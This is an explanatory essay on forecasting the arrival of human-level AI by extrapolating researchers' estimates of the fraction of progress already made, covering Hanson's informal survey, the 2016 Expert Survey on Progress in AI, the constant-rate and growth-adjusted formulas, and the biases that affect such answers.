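# Estimating the time to human-level AI from the fraction of the distance already covered

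## The calculation and what it assumes

Human-level artificial intelligence (AI) is software that performs as well as people do at the tasks in question. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence (AGI) when those tasks span most of what a human mind can do. Some forecasters estimate when it will arrive by asking experts for a date, and others by extrapolating the growth of computing power. Another method is to estimate what share of the distance to human level researchers covered over a period of past years, then calculate how long the rest would take at the same speed.

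The economist Robin Hanson proposed the method in a 2012 blog post, *AI Progress Estimate*, where he guessed that the part of AI he knew best had come 5 to 10% of the way to human level in twenty years. Machine-learning researchers answered a similar question in the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), and others have since estimated the fraction from test scores.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, a page by the research group that ran the 2016 survey, reproduces the wording of the question, which defines three points. Each researcher thought of a subfield of AI, such as language processing or robotics. Point A was where the subfield stood when the researcher started in it, B was where it stood at the time of the survey, and C was where it would have to be for software to have "roughly human level abilities at the tasks studied in this area". The researcher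 then estimated what fraction of the distance from A to C the subfield had covered by B.

Call that fraction f, and let n be the number of years from A to B. If the speed never changes, the whole distance takes n/f years. Of these, n have already gone, which leaves:

years remaining = n/f − n = n(1 − f)/f

The calculation assumes that progress continues at a constant rate. It divides the length of a past period by f, the fraction of the distance to human-level AI covered in that period, then subtracts the length of the period to get the years remaining. Over a twenty-year period, an f of 1% leaves 1,980 years, 5% leaves 380, 10% leaves 180 and 20% leaves 80. AI Impacts does the same calculation, then also subtracts the years that have passed since each researcher answered.

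Those four results differ by a factor of 25 because f is in the denominator. Answering 5% when the correct figure is 4% makes the result wrong by 100 years, while answering 20% instead of 19% makes it wrong by about five. In general, a small error in f changes the result by about n/f² times the error, so each percentage point changes it by about 80 years at 5% and about 2,000 years at 1%. It seems unlikely that anyone can tell 1% of a vaguely defined distance from 2% of it, yet changing the answer from 1% to 2% shortens the estimate by a thousand years. Underestimating f also distorts the result more than overestimating it by the same amount. If the true value is 5%, the correct result is 380 years, but an answer three points too low gives 980 and an answer three points too high gives 230.

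Even a perfectly accurate f would give the right date only under four assumptions:

- C is a definite point, the same for everyone who answers, and it does not move.
- Some scale exists on which the distance from A to C has a length.
- The results for separate subfields combine into a date for AI as a whole by a known rule.
- The speed stays what it was, on average, between A and B.

### Where human level lies

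Researchers have defined C in many ways since the physicist Mark Gubrud first used the term AGI in 1997, for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed". In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) quote his definition and offer a more testable standard. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, across ten mental faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system might then beat the median person on all ten faculties or, which is far harder, reach the 99th percentile on all of them.

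*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten abilities. It leaves out motor skills and specialised professional knowledge because it is meant to measure mental ability rather than economic effects. Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021) requires that AGI perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more money than a human would charge. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review, defines AGI as systems able to do most economically valuable work at or above human level. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe a more distant threshold, "Replacement AI", which does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people.

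The C in the 2016 question differs from all of these, because it covered only the tasks that one subfield studies. The choice of definition greatly affects the estimate. Suppose a field has moved 10 units from A in twenty years. If human level lies 50 units from A, then f is 20% and, at that rate, 80 years remain. If a stricter definition puts it at 100 units, f is 10% and 180 years remain, so doubling the total distance more than doubles the remaining time.

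Direct forecasts show the same sensitivity. In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues (2025) found a median date of 2047 for an even chance that machines outperform people at every task, and of 2116 for an even chance that labour is fully automated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* attributes the difference to the economic deployment that full automation would need on top of capability. That may explain part of the gap, but occupations consist of tasks, so some of the 69 years probably comes from how respondents interpreted the two phrases.

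The calculation also assumes that C stays fixed. Hanson asked people to judge a field as researchers had conceived it twenty years earlier, because people looking back can redefine the field as whatever went well. People can also make the opposite mistake by raising their idea of human level each time software passes an old test. C then moves further away as B advances, and f comes out too low.

### The scale and the subfields

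The percentage of the distance covered depends on how distance is measured. Burnell and colleagues write that no clear framework exists for measuring progress toward AGI, and they find large gaps in the available tests for attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). A researcher who answers "5%" is therefore using a personal scale, and the same history gives different fractions on linear and logarithmic scales. Davidson lists how far AI has come since 1956 among the difficult judgments that his forecasting method sets aside.

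The choice of scale also affects the measured speed of progress. If progress never stopped or reversed, one can construct a scale on which it was perfectly steady. Whether past progress counts as steady therefore depends partly on the scale chosen, and past steadiness helps with forecasting only if progress on the same scale will stay steady over the remaining distance.

The estimate also depends on whether AI reaches human level when the fastest subfield does, when the median one does, or only when all of them do. If five hypothetical subfields covered 1%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 20% of their distances in twenty years, the fastest would reach human level in another 80 years, the median in 380 and the slowest in 1,980. AI Impacts uses the median but notes that it could mislead, because people might call a system AGI once a few subfields have reached human level, or because AGI might depend on subfields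 that do not exist yet.

The median is a better summary than the mean, because the mean gives different answers depending on when it is taken. The mean of the five fractions is 8.2%, which gives 224 years, while the mean of the five separate estimates is 600 years. The median gives the same answer either way, because the subfield with the middle fraction also has the middle estimate.

Some definitions of human level already say how to combine separate abilities. A system that must beat the median person on all ten faculties qualifies only when its weakest faculty passes that mark. A total score built from ten equally weighted abilities lets strength in one offset weakness in another. Hendrycks and colleagues warn against reading too much into their own total because a system could score 90% overall while scoring zero on storing new long-term memories, which would leave it with a kind of amnesia.

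### When the speed grows

Constant speed is the easiest assumption to relax. If the speed at A is v and grows at a continuous yearly rate g, the speed after t years is v·e^(gt). The distance covered in any period is the integral of the speed over that period.

1. From A to B the field covers v(e^(gn) − 1)/g. This is the fraction f of the whole.
2. From B to C, in a further T years, it covers v·e^(gn)(e^(gT) − 1)/g. This is the remaining fraction, 1 − f.
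3. Divide the expression in step 2 by the one in step 1. The starting speed v drops out: e^(gn)(e^(gT) − 1)/(e^(gn) − 1) = (1 − f)/f.
4. Multiply both sides by 1 − e^(−gn), which is the same as (e^(gn) − 1)/e^(gn). Then add 1, take logarithms and divide by g.

The result is:

T = ln[1 + ((1 − f)/f)(1 − e^(−gn))]/g

As g approaches zero, this expression approaches the earlier n(1 − f)/f. For f = 5%, n = 20 and g = 5%, the ratio (1 − f)/f is 19 and 1 − e^(−1) is 0.632. Their product is 12.0. Adding 1 gives 13.0, whose natural logarithm is 2.57, and dividing that by 0.05 gives 51 years. The table shows the years remaining for other values of f and g, again with n = 20.

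| Fraction covered | Constant speed | g = 3% | g = 5% | g = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,980 | 127 | 83 | 45 |
| 5% | 380 | 75 | 51 | 29 |
| 10% | 180 | 54 | 38 | 22 |
| 20% | 80 | 34 | 25 | 15 |

If the speed of progress grows by 3% a year, the estimate falls from 380 years to 75. A researcher could easily miss growth that slow, since the speed takes 23 years to double. Part of the reduction comes from past growth alone. If the speed has grown by 5% a year for twenty years, today's speed is about 1.6 times the average for the period, so the remaining 95% would take 240 years instead of 380 even if growth stopped now.

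Growth also makes errors in f matter much less, because f is now inside a logarithm. The results for f = 1% and f = 20% differ by a factor of 25 at constant speed, but by a factor of three when g is 10%. Halving a small f adds roughly the time it takes the speed to double, about 14 years at g = 5%. The result now depends more on g, which is no easier to estimate than f and has to stay constant for decades.

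The same formula covers a slowdown, where g is below zero. If a field's speed shrinks by a fixed percentage each year, the total distance it can ever cover is limited. A field that came 5% of the way in twenty years will never reach C if its speed falls by about 0.26% or more a year.

### What might hold steady

Whether to expect g to be zero depends on how progress relates to research inputs, such as researchers' time, computing power and money. Progress might be steady per year, regardless of inputs. It might be proportional to inputs, so that twice as many researchers cover twice the distance in a year. Or each doubling of inputs might bring the same amount of progress, so that going from 1,000 researchers to 2,000 brings as much as going from 2,000 to 4,000.

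As long as inputs grow at a constant exponential rate, steady progress per doubling of inputs is also steady progress per year. For example, inputs that grow at 5% a year double every 14 years, so every 14 years bring the same advance. If the growth rate changes, progress per year changes too. The next table shows the years remaining under three futures for a field that covered 5% of its distance in twenty years while its yearly inputs grew at 5%.

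| What is steady | Inputs keep growing at 5% | Growth drops to 2.5% | Inputs stop growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress per year | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| Progress per unit of effort | 51 | 78 | 240 |
| Progress per doubling of inputs | 380 | 760 | never |

If each doubling of inputs yields the same amount of progress, then a constant-rate extrapolation implicitly assumes that inputs will keep doubling at their past pace throughout the remaining time.

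The history of computer chips is one test of whether progress is steady. The number of transistors on a chip has doubled about every two years for half a century. An OECD chapter cites Bloom and colleagues (2020), who found that the research effort behind those doublings grew nearly twentyfold. If we count progress in doublings, each unit of effort now produces about a twentieth of what it once did, so progress per unit of effort has not been steady. The record fits steady progress per year, but it fits steady progress per doubling of effort about equally well if effort grew at a constant percentage rate, so we cannot tell from chips alone which is right.

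Davidson favors doublings, based on a standard economic model of research. In the model, the level of technology, A (here a quantity, not the starting point), rises each year by δ·L·A^φ, where L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ reflects whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier or harder. Twentieth-century research fields typically improved by a roughly constant percentage each year while their researcher numbers grew exponentially, so he takes φ to be less than 1. A^(1 − φ) then rises in proportion to the total researcher-years so far, which means each doubling of that total multiplies A by the same factor. If equal percentage increases in A count as equal progress, each doubling brings the same amount of progress.

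He therefore measures the time to AGI in steps of 1% more total researcher-years or, in a variant, 1% more computing power for the largest system. The number of steps per year stays constant only if researcher numbers, or computing power, keep growing at a constant exponential rate. Slower growth pushes dates back. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gives an illustrative scenario, based on OpenAI's own spending forecasts, in which AI that completes month-long tasks with a 50% success rate arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

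## Hanson's informal survey of long-serving AI researchers

Hanson worked as an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, first at Lockheed and then at NASA. In August 2012 he presented a paper at the conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (UAI), and the other talks led him to compare the field with what it had been when he left. The demo that impressed him most was a program that described short videos in sentences. Human judges rated 26.7% of its descriptions true and thought 7.9% picked out something important in the video.

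Hanson's own guess of 5 to 10% covered only probability-related work. He saw no noticeable acceleration over the twenty years. He thought progress might even have slowed over thirty years, because Judea Pearl's 1988 book on probabilistic reasoning had been such a big advance. A few others at UAI who had spent twenty years in the field roughly agreed.

Over the next five years he asked researchers he met the same two questions: how far their subfield had come in twenty years, compared with the distance to human level, and whether progress had sped up. He met them at the Singularity Summit, a conference on AGI, a workshop on social computing and several closed meetings, and he added their answers to his post. The table below combines the answers in the post with those listed in AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey*.

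| Year | Person | Subfield | Covered in 20 years | Change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Hanson and a few UAI attendees | Probability-related AI | 5–10% | None |
| 2012 | Melanie Mitchell | Analogical reasoning | 5% | None |
| 2012 | Murray Shanahan | Knowledge representation | 10% | None |
| 2013 | Wendy Hall | Computer-assisted training | Under 1% | No answer |
| 2013 | Claire Cardie | Language processing | 20% | No answer |
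| 2013 | Boi Faltings | Constraint satisfaction | Past human level before the period began | No answer |
| 2014 | Aaron Dollar | Robotic grasping | Under 1% | Faster |
| 2014 | Timothy Meese | Early vision in humans | 5% | Slower |
| 2015 | Francesca Rossi | Constraint reasoning | 10% | Slower |
| 2015 | Margaret Boden | None in particular | 5% | No answer |
| 2015 | David Kelley | Big data analysis | 5% | Faster, in the last 2–3 years only |
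| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Constraint satisfaction | At human level before the period began | No answer |
| 2016 | Henry Kautz | Language | 10% | Faster in the last 5 years |
| 2016 | Jeff Legault | Robotics | 5% | Faster, in the last 5 years only |
| 2017 | Thore Husfeldt | Explanations people can understand | Under 0.5% | No answer |

Peter Norvig, then a research director at Google, also replied in 2014 but gave no fraction. He agreed with Cardie and Faltings, and said that speech recognition and machine translation had gone from unusable to usable in twenty years. Answering deeper questions still had far to go, while search engines had far surpassed people at finding relevant pages. One percentage can't describe a field whose progress varies so much between tasks, and some of the people who did give a percentage probably had the same difficulty.

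### From fifteen answers to 372 years

In 2020 AI Impacts turned these answers into a date by constant-rate extrapolation. Mitchell's 5% dates from 2012, so 8 years come off as well as the 20 already spent:

20/0.05 − 20 − 8 = 372 years

If we order the fifteen answers by the date they imply for human-level AI, starting with the two that imply it had already been reached, Mitchell's comes eighth. The median date is therefore hers, 2392.

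Four other people also said 5%, and their answers come out at 374 to 376 years. The next answer below Mitchell's is the UAI group's, which gives about 239 years if we take the middle of their range. The median drops to that figure if we leave out Meese, who studies human vision rather than AI, and Boden, who had no particular subfield in mind, or if we count the UAI group as four people instead of one. If everyone who said 5% had said 7%, which is hardly a different opinion, the median would be about 258 years. The answers therefore support a range of roughly two to four centuries at constant speed, and are too imprecise to justify the third digit of 372.

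Hanson also gives a range of two to four centuries in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*, where the estimate is important to the argument. The book describes an economy run by ems, or brain emulations, which are computer copies of particular human brains. Scott Alexander explains in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) that Hanson expects ems in a century or so and assumes that other kinds of AI are too hard to arrive before them.

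Hanson's calculation in the book starts from a typical answer of 5 to 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years. At that rate, half the subfields would reach human level in between 20/0.10 = 200 and 20/0.05 = 400 years. He expects broad human-level AI to take longer, because it would need human-level ability in most subfields.

How much longer depends on how many of the fifteen answers count as "most". Twelve of them imply human level within 376 years of 2020, so setting the threshold at twelve hardly changes the result. Setting it at thirteen raises the result to almost 2,000 years, because Hall, Dollar and Husfeldt thought their subfields had made almost no progress.

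AI as a whole could also reach human level well before the median subfield does. Peter McCluskey's *AGI Timelines* (Bayesian Investor, 2016) distinguishes two meanings of "subfield". If it means a set of tasks that AI must handle, such as vision or language, then the median seems reasonable, and the slow subfields might matter even more. If it means a strategy for building intelligence, a few good strategies could make the rest obsolete, and the obsolete ones would never need to reach human level. McCluskey's example is genetic algorithms, which improve programs by imitating natural selection and by 2016 looked fairly obsolete next to neural networks.

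Hanson's list includes both tasks, such as grasping, and items closer to strategies, such as constraint satisfaction. McCluskey found that the two kinds gave fairly similar fractions, which made him think the median was somewhat informative. Even so, granting the book's assumptions about ems, he gave only about a 15% chance that Hanson was basically right about the timing of AI other than ems.

### Fields as people saw them twenty years earlier

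In October 2013, alongside that month's answers, Hanson added his rule about judging each field by its old definition, citing selection bias. Suppose a field set out in 1993 to solve ten problems, solved two, and by 2013 consisted mostly of people working on extensions of those two. The field has done very well by its 2013 definition, but eight of the original problems remain unsolved.

But the rule excludes any subfield that began only ten years ago, however fast it has moved. McCluskey makes a related complaint in his Bayesian Investor post. He argues that some changes in what AI researchers work on are fads, but others reflect what they have learned. He expected many of the older subfields to be dead ends because AI was so immature when people defined them. If he is right, the survey measures progress in subfields that researchers had good reason to leave.

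Requiring twenty years of experience may add another bias in the same direction. Researchers often move on once their problems are solved, so those still in a subfield after two decades are more likely to be working on problems that have resisted solution. The filter isn't perfect, since Faltings and Kautz both reported on a subfield that had passed human level long before. But in the larger 2016 survey, people with at least twenty years in their subfield also gave answers that implied a much longer wait than everyone else's.

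### How much the sample can bear

Hanson never claimed that this was a careful survey, and he wrote in 2012 that surveying senior experts in other areas would be useful. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, reviewed forecasts of human-level AI in 2016 and described his participants as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". According to McCluskey, Alexander complained that Hanson had chosen informal surveys that suited his biases over ones with validated methods. McCluskey thought that forecasters should be glad to have both kinds.

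The survey has more specific problems than its small sample. Hanson asked the questions himself, often in conversation, and his own guess of 5 to 10% appeared at the top of a public post. Nine of the fifteen answers fall within that range. AI may really have moved at about that speed, but some people may have known his number and stayed close to it. Even someone who had never seen it might say 5% to mean "not much", and that answer then goes into the calculation as if it were a measurement.

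The answers about acceleration are even sparser. Six of the fifteen entries have none, perhaps because Hanson didn't always ask. Of the other nine, three saw no change, four saw progress speeding up and two saw it slowing down. AI Impacts' list opens with the statement that only one person observed acceleration, which was true until 2015 but no longer matches its table.

All four reports of acceleration date from 2014 or later, and three of them place it in the few years before the researcher answered. Legault, who estimated that robotics had covered 5% of the distance in twenty years, gave no figure for the acceleration. If the speed had held constant for fifteen years and then doubled for the last five, the field would now be covering 0.4% of the distance a year. The remaining 95% would then take about 240 years even with no further acceleration, compared with 380 years if the speed had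 been constant throughout.

### Hanson's defence in 2019

Hanson still thought human-level AI was at least a century away, perhaps several, when AI Impacts interviewed him on 5 September 2019. In *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he accepted that researchers asked directly for a date tend to say 40 or 50 years. He had two main reasons for distrusting those dates and expecting a long wait.

One reason comes from construal-level theory in psychology, which holds that people are confident in simple theories and neglect messy details when they think about something broadly and from a distance, but see the difficulties when they think about it close up. In Hanson's example, someone may feel sure of having a happy marriage one day, yet be unsure whether their current relationship will last the week. Asking when human-level AI will arrive prompts the distant kind of thinking. A researcher who has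 worked on the same hard problems for twenty years, and is asked how far they have come, will remember what still doesn't work.

He also pointed out that the direct forecasts contradict each other. In an earlier survey, researchers expected it to take roughly twice as long for most people to lose their jobs as for computers to do almost everything. The 2023 round of ESPAI found the same kind of gap.

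The inconsistency is a good reason to distrust the dates, but a weaker reason to trust the fractions. Researchers lived through the progress so far, but to say that it was 5% of the whole, they must also judge the distance that remains, which they can only do in the abstract. Close attention to obstacles could distort that judgment too, by making the remaining distance look longer than it is. Construal-level theory therefore gives a reason to expect questions about dates and fractions to get different answers, but we would need a track record to tell which answers are better.

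Hanson's other reason is that innovation mostly comes in small steps. Suppose the average wait for human-level AI is 200 years. If everything depended on a single discovery that was equally likely to come in any year, there would be a 1 in 200 chance of it each year, and Hanson agreed that this would be high enough to justify preparing now. He doubted that AI would work this way, for several reasons:

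- In every academic field, the few most-cited papers receive a fairly small share of all citations.
- The best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on, and the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total improvement.
- AlphaGo, the Go program that beat a world champion in 2016, did look like a jump, but Hanson thought it no bigger than others in the previous 70 years of computing. He recalled an analysis which found it on trend once one allowed for the computing power behind it.

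The chance of reaching human-level AI early depends heavily on the number of steps left. Suppose that progress requires a series of equally hard discoveries, each arriving at random, and that they take 200 years in total on average. With one discovery, the chance of human-level AI within 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/200), or about 14%. With four discoveries that take 50 years each on average, the chance is about 0.3%. If there are thousands of small steps, as Hanson believes, human-level AI within 30 years is practically impossible under this model.

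But the 200 years is an assumption of the model. Progress in small steps reduces the spread around the average wait, but it doesn't help us estimate the average. If the true fraction for a typical subfield were 20% instead of 5%, many small steps would bring it to human level in about 80 years without anything that looked like a sudden breakthrough.

Estimating a fraction also assumes that progress comes in something like small steps. A reader of Overcoming Bias, Hanson's blog, argued that if intelligence consists of a vast number of roughly equal insights, an answer of 5% could mean that researchers have found 5% of them. If intelligence depends on a few undiscovered laws, researchers can say much less about how far they have to go. Hanson takes the first view. He thinks that brains are smart because they contain many tools, none fully general, and that AI will need many as well.

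Hanson told AI Impacts that he would change his mind if he saw examples of single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance. He suggested that researchers separately vary a system's architecture (its overall design) and the effort put into it. A better architecture that improved performance by 10% would hardly affect when AI arrives, but one that improved it by a factor of 10 or 100 could suddenly put one team far ahead of the others.

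### When the past stops being a guide

Hanson conceded in the interview that "If the regime would change, then past experience is not relevant." He used "regime" to mean the kinds of problems researchers work on, and their tools, people and incentives. His inference from the survey works only if these stay similar.

In 2019 Hanson saw no sign that they had changed. He had lived through one AI boom and counted others in the 1930s and the 1960s, and in each of them people pointed to impressive demos. In *This Time Isn't Different*, he notes that most earlier booms also had cheaper hardware, better algorithms and more data, the features said to set the current boom apart. He also argues that if jobs differ, say by many factors of ten, in how good a machine must be to do them, then even exponential improvement in machines displaces workers only gradually.

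That explains how a boom can disappoint, but it doesn't show that the tools have stayed the same. If one strategy made the others obsolete, as McCluskey worried, that would be a regime change in Hanson's own sense. The people in the table mostly described subfields with their own methods, and the survey treats each subfield's past speed as a guide to its future. Large language models can write stories, answer questions and solve some problems outside their training, so the same system now works on tasks that used to belong to separate subfields. Twenty years of slow progress on explanation or analogy with older methods is weak evidence of how fast such a system will improve at them. I think this is the most serious objection to the survey, more serious than the small sample, because asking a thousand veterans in 2012 would not have answered it.

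### His later dates

Hanson has since given an earlier date than the survey implies. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, he gives even odds that a machine will match or exceed most people in every intellectual domain by roughly 2150. He is very uncertain about the date but "pretty sure" that it won't happen within thirty years. The article is undated but mentions GPT-3 and DALL-E as the demos in the news, so it is probably from about 2022 or 2023.

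The year 2150 is 242 years before AI Impacts' 2392, but the gap need not mean that Mitchell greatly changed her mind. If the speed of progress in her subfield had been growing by 1.2% a year and kept doing so, her 5% would imply reaching human level about 135 years after she answered, in the late 2140s.

Hanson bases his argument for 2150 on what the world economy spends on different kinds of work, not on his survey. It spends far more on human workers than on machines, far more on machines than on computers, and far more on computers than on AI. AI's share has long been very low and has risen very slowly, and he would start worrying about AI displacing people only once that share became high. He also recalls that demos in 1983 persuaded him that human-level AI was near, and he now thinks people judge such distances badly.

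The same is true of Overcoming Bias' *How Much More Innovation Before Pause?*, which Hanson seems to have written in late 2023 or early 2024. He assumes that innovation is proportional to the size of the world economy, and that the economy will shrink once population starts falling, in perhaps thirty years. The innovation remaining before a pause of several centuries would then equal what about 60 to 90 more years of today's pattern of growth would produce. He calls reaching human-level AI within that limit "quite a challenge".

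This is hard to reconcile with a median of 2150. In his later model, the economy would by then have been shrinking for about a century and innovation would have slowed greatly. If AI needs as much innovation as steady growth would produce by 2150, it would not arrive until after the pause, so the new argument seems to imply either an earlier date or a much later one.

In his most recent remarks, an Info-Tech interview titled *Robin Hanson* that appears to date from 2026, Hanson says he has come to fear, and maybe even expect, that the future he described in *The Age of Em* will come later than he had hoped. He still sees a substantial chance that ems will be the first human-level AI.

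## The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts put Hanson's question in writing to a larger group of researchers, as part of the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI. They ran the survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, and contacted people who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences. If progress continued at a constant rate, the median answer would put human-level AI in 2056, compared with 2392 for Hanson's survey.

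### The question and the answers

In AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), researchers named the area of AI they had worked in for longest and said how many years they had spent in it. They then estimated the percentage of the distance from A to C that the area had covered in that time. They also said whether progress had been faster in the first or second half of those years, or about the same in both. Each estimate therefore covers the researcher's own time in the area, whereas Hanson asked everyone about the same twenty years.

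AI Impacts used 107 of the 111 answers to the fraction question. It left out the four people who said their subfield had covered 100% or more of the distance, because it wanted to know how long the unfinished subfields would take. Leaving them out makes little difference, since adding them back would move the median only two places down the sorted list.

Take an invented researcher who started in speech recognition in 2006 and said in 2016 that it had come 20% of the way:

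1. At that speed, the whole distance takes 10/0.20 = 50 years.
2. Ten of those years have gone, which leaves 40 from 2016.
3. AI Impacts counts from 2020, so it subtracts another four. That leaves 36 years and gives a date of 2056.

This happens to equal the median for all 107 people. Someone who started in 2011 would imply the same date by saying 11%, and someone who started in 1996 by saying 33%.

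| Group | People | Median years from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 107 | 36 | 2056 |
| Under 10 years in the subfield | 69 | 24 | 2044 |
| 10 years or more | 38 | 86 | 2106 |
| 20 years or more | 8 | 142 | 2162 |
| Machine learning as a whole | 69 (as reported) | 32 | 2052 |
| Narrow subfields | 70 (as reported) | 44 | 2064 |

The numbers of people with more and less than ten years' experience add up to 107, but the numbers for broad and narrow subfields add up to 139. AI Impacts doesn't explain the extra 32. Its charts cut off four answers above 1,000 years, three in the broad group and one in the narrow group, which suggests that the groups don't overlap and that at least one of the counts is wrong. If 69 of the 107 people were in the broad group, the other 38 must have been in the narrow group. The split by experience has the same two numbers, so someone may have copied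 a figure from one analysis into the other.

The 12-year difference between broad and narrow subfields is odd. If machine learning as a whole reached human level, each subfield within it presumably would have too, so the date for the whole field should be later. The difference may arise because many people who named "deep learning" as their area had joined it recently. Grouping respondents by breadth would then partly group them by experience, which makes a much bigger difference.

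### Why experience lengthens the estimate

In February 2020, Hanson pointed out to AI Impacts that he had asked only people with at least twenty years in their field, and he suggested applying the same filter to the 2016 data. The filter raised the median estimate from 36 years to 142.

That is still well short of 372, but the underlying opinions differ less than the dates suggest. A researcher with exactly twenty years in a subfield implies 142 years by answering that it has come 12% of the way, and roughly 372 by answering 5%. Some of the remaining gap may come from the choice of subfields, because Hanson's list includes analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody named in 2016.

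The figure of 142 is also very uncertain because it comes from eight people. With a random sample of eight, even the range from the second-lowest answer to the second-highest would miss the true median about 7% of the time. The median for the 38 people with at least ten years of experience is a better guide, and at 86 years it is still more than three times the newcomers' 24.

AI Impacts offers two explanations for why newcomers report faster progress than long-serving researchers. Most of the progress may have come recently, so that long-serving researchers average it with slow early years that newcomers didn't experience. Or newcomers may overestimate how much progress matters.

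There is good evidence that progress has sped up recently. In the survey, 67% of researchers said progress was faster in the second half of their time in the field, including a majority of every group in the table. Four of Hanson's respondents also said progress was getting faster.

But the speed-up would have to be extreme to explain the whole difference. AI Impacts doesn't report the typical experience in each group, so suppose it was 5 years for people with under ten years' experience and 16 for the others. If the two groups agree about what happened, the 16-year researchers must report at least as much progress as the 5-year ones, because their period includes the same five years. Their estimate of the time remaining from 2016 can then be at most 16/5 = 3.2 times as long, and it reaches that limit only if the subfield made no progress in the first 11 of those 16 years.

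The two medians are 90 and 28 years from 2016, which is also a ratio of 3.2. If the speed of progress had doubled every three and a half years, the ratio would have been only 2.1. Acceleration could therefore explain much of the effect, but probably not all of it.

The idea that newcomers overrate progress has less support. If they were too impressed by recent results, they would probably also give earlier dates for human-level AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found no significant effect of time in the field on the dates researchers gave in the 2023 round. This evidence is indirect, since most of the respondents were different and seven eventful years had passed. Still, it fits better with the explanation that newcomers and veterans agree about the present but average progress over different past periods.

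People may also give much the same percentage however long they have been in the field. Someone who means "a modest amount" might say 15% after five years and 15% after twenty-five. The years remaining are n(1 − f)/f, so if f is the same for everyone, the estimate grows in proportion to n:

| Years in the subfield | Years from 2020 if everyone says 15% | Median of the matching group |
|---|---|---|
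| 5 | 24 | 24 (under 10 years) |
| 16 | 87 | 86 (10 years or more) |
| 25 | 138 | 142 (20 years or more) |

The close match depends on guesses about how long each group had worked in the field. But the same pattern would appear if researchers all gave the same percentage, whatever it was, regardless of their experience, and it would not be evidence about AI. A survey could test this by asking some researchers about the past five years and others, with the same experience, about the past twenty. Similar percentages from both groups would be strong evidence against the method.

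Newcomers and veterans may also work in different subfields. Newcomers tend to join areas that are moving fast, so asking only veterans may overrepresent slow ones, as it may have done in Hanson's survey. In that case both groups could be right about their own subfields. Comparing people within a single subfield would help, but AI Impacts counts 42 subfields among 107 answers, so few are large enough for a comparison.

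These explanations lead to different forecasts. If progress really did speed up, the newcomers' 24 years reflects the current speed better than the veterans' 142, and even 24 is too long if the speed keeps growing. Allowing for growth also brings the groups' forecasts closer together: if the speed grows at 5% a year, a 20-year veteran's answer of 12% implies 31 years from 2020 instead of 142, and a 5-year researcher's answer of 15% implies 12 instead of 24. But if the years before 2016 were an unusual burst, the veterans' longer average is the better guide. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because researchers said only which half was faster, not by how much.

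### Grace's puzzle

Grace had noticed before the survey that the two kinds of forecast conflict. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015), she observed that researchers who named a date expected human-level AI in thirty or forty years. But most of the people Hanson asked thought their subfields had covered only 5 or 10% of the distance in twenty years, with little sign of acceleration. At constant speed, the remaining distance would take another 180 to 380 years. She listed nine possible explanations for the conflict, and the 2016 results bear on most of them.

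Some possible explanations for the conflict between the two kinds of estimate concern Hanson's survey. His small sample might have happened to include people from slow subfields, or people who are hard to impress. Talking to him might also have made people more modest or more inclined to agree with him. Or the people willing to estimate a fraction might differ from those willing to name a date. In 2016 Grace and Salvatier put both questions in writing to researchers from the same two conferences, and the median fraction no longer implied centuries. The sample and the setting therefore probably explain a good part of the conflict. They don't explain why the answers of people with twenty years' experience still implied a much longer wait than everyone else's.

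The explanation in her title is psychological. People who picture how their own project will unfold, which psychologists call taking the inside view, tend to badly underestimate how long it will take. The outside view, which extrapolates from similar past cases, is usually more accurate. Asking for a date may prompt the inside view, while asking for a fraction prompts the outside view. Hanson's argument from construal-level theory is similar. If this were the main reason for the conflict, though, the fraction question should have given much later dates than the direct question in 2016 too, but both questions gave the same median date.

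Grace also considered ways in which both answers could be right:

- Researchers may expect a few fast subfields to produce the full range of human skills, in which case the speed of the typical subfield matters little.
- They may know of reasons to expect acceleration that don't show up in their account of the past.
- They may think of progress as steady exponential growth and not call that acceleration. If a subfield has covered 5% of the distance and the share doubles every eight years, it reaches 100% in about 35 years. The same person could then sincerely say "5%", "no acceleration" and "35 years".

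The exponential-growth idea works only if researchers describe their progress as steady, but in 2016 two-thirds said that it had sped up. Their answers are less puzzling, because having covered only a small fraction of the distance is compatible with reaching human-level AI in a few decades if progress keeps accelerating.

Her remaining explanations are that one question or the other is so hard that its answers mean nothing. She suggested comparing the two styles of question on similar predictions that people could check sooner. The 2016 survey didn't make that comparison, but it showed how much answers to the direct question depend on its wording.

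### Dates for all tasks and for all jobs

Grace and Salvatier asked some researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median researcher gave it an even chance within 40 years. They asked others about particular occupations and then about the automation of all occupations, to which the median researcher gave an even chance within 90 years.

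A machine that is better than people at every task should be able to do every job, so the date for all jobs should be no later than the date for all tasks. Just as strangely, the median forecast for a machine that could replace AI researchers was 50 years, ten years longer than the forecast for machines that are better than people at every task.

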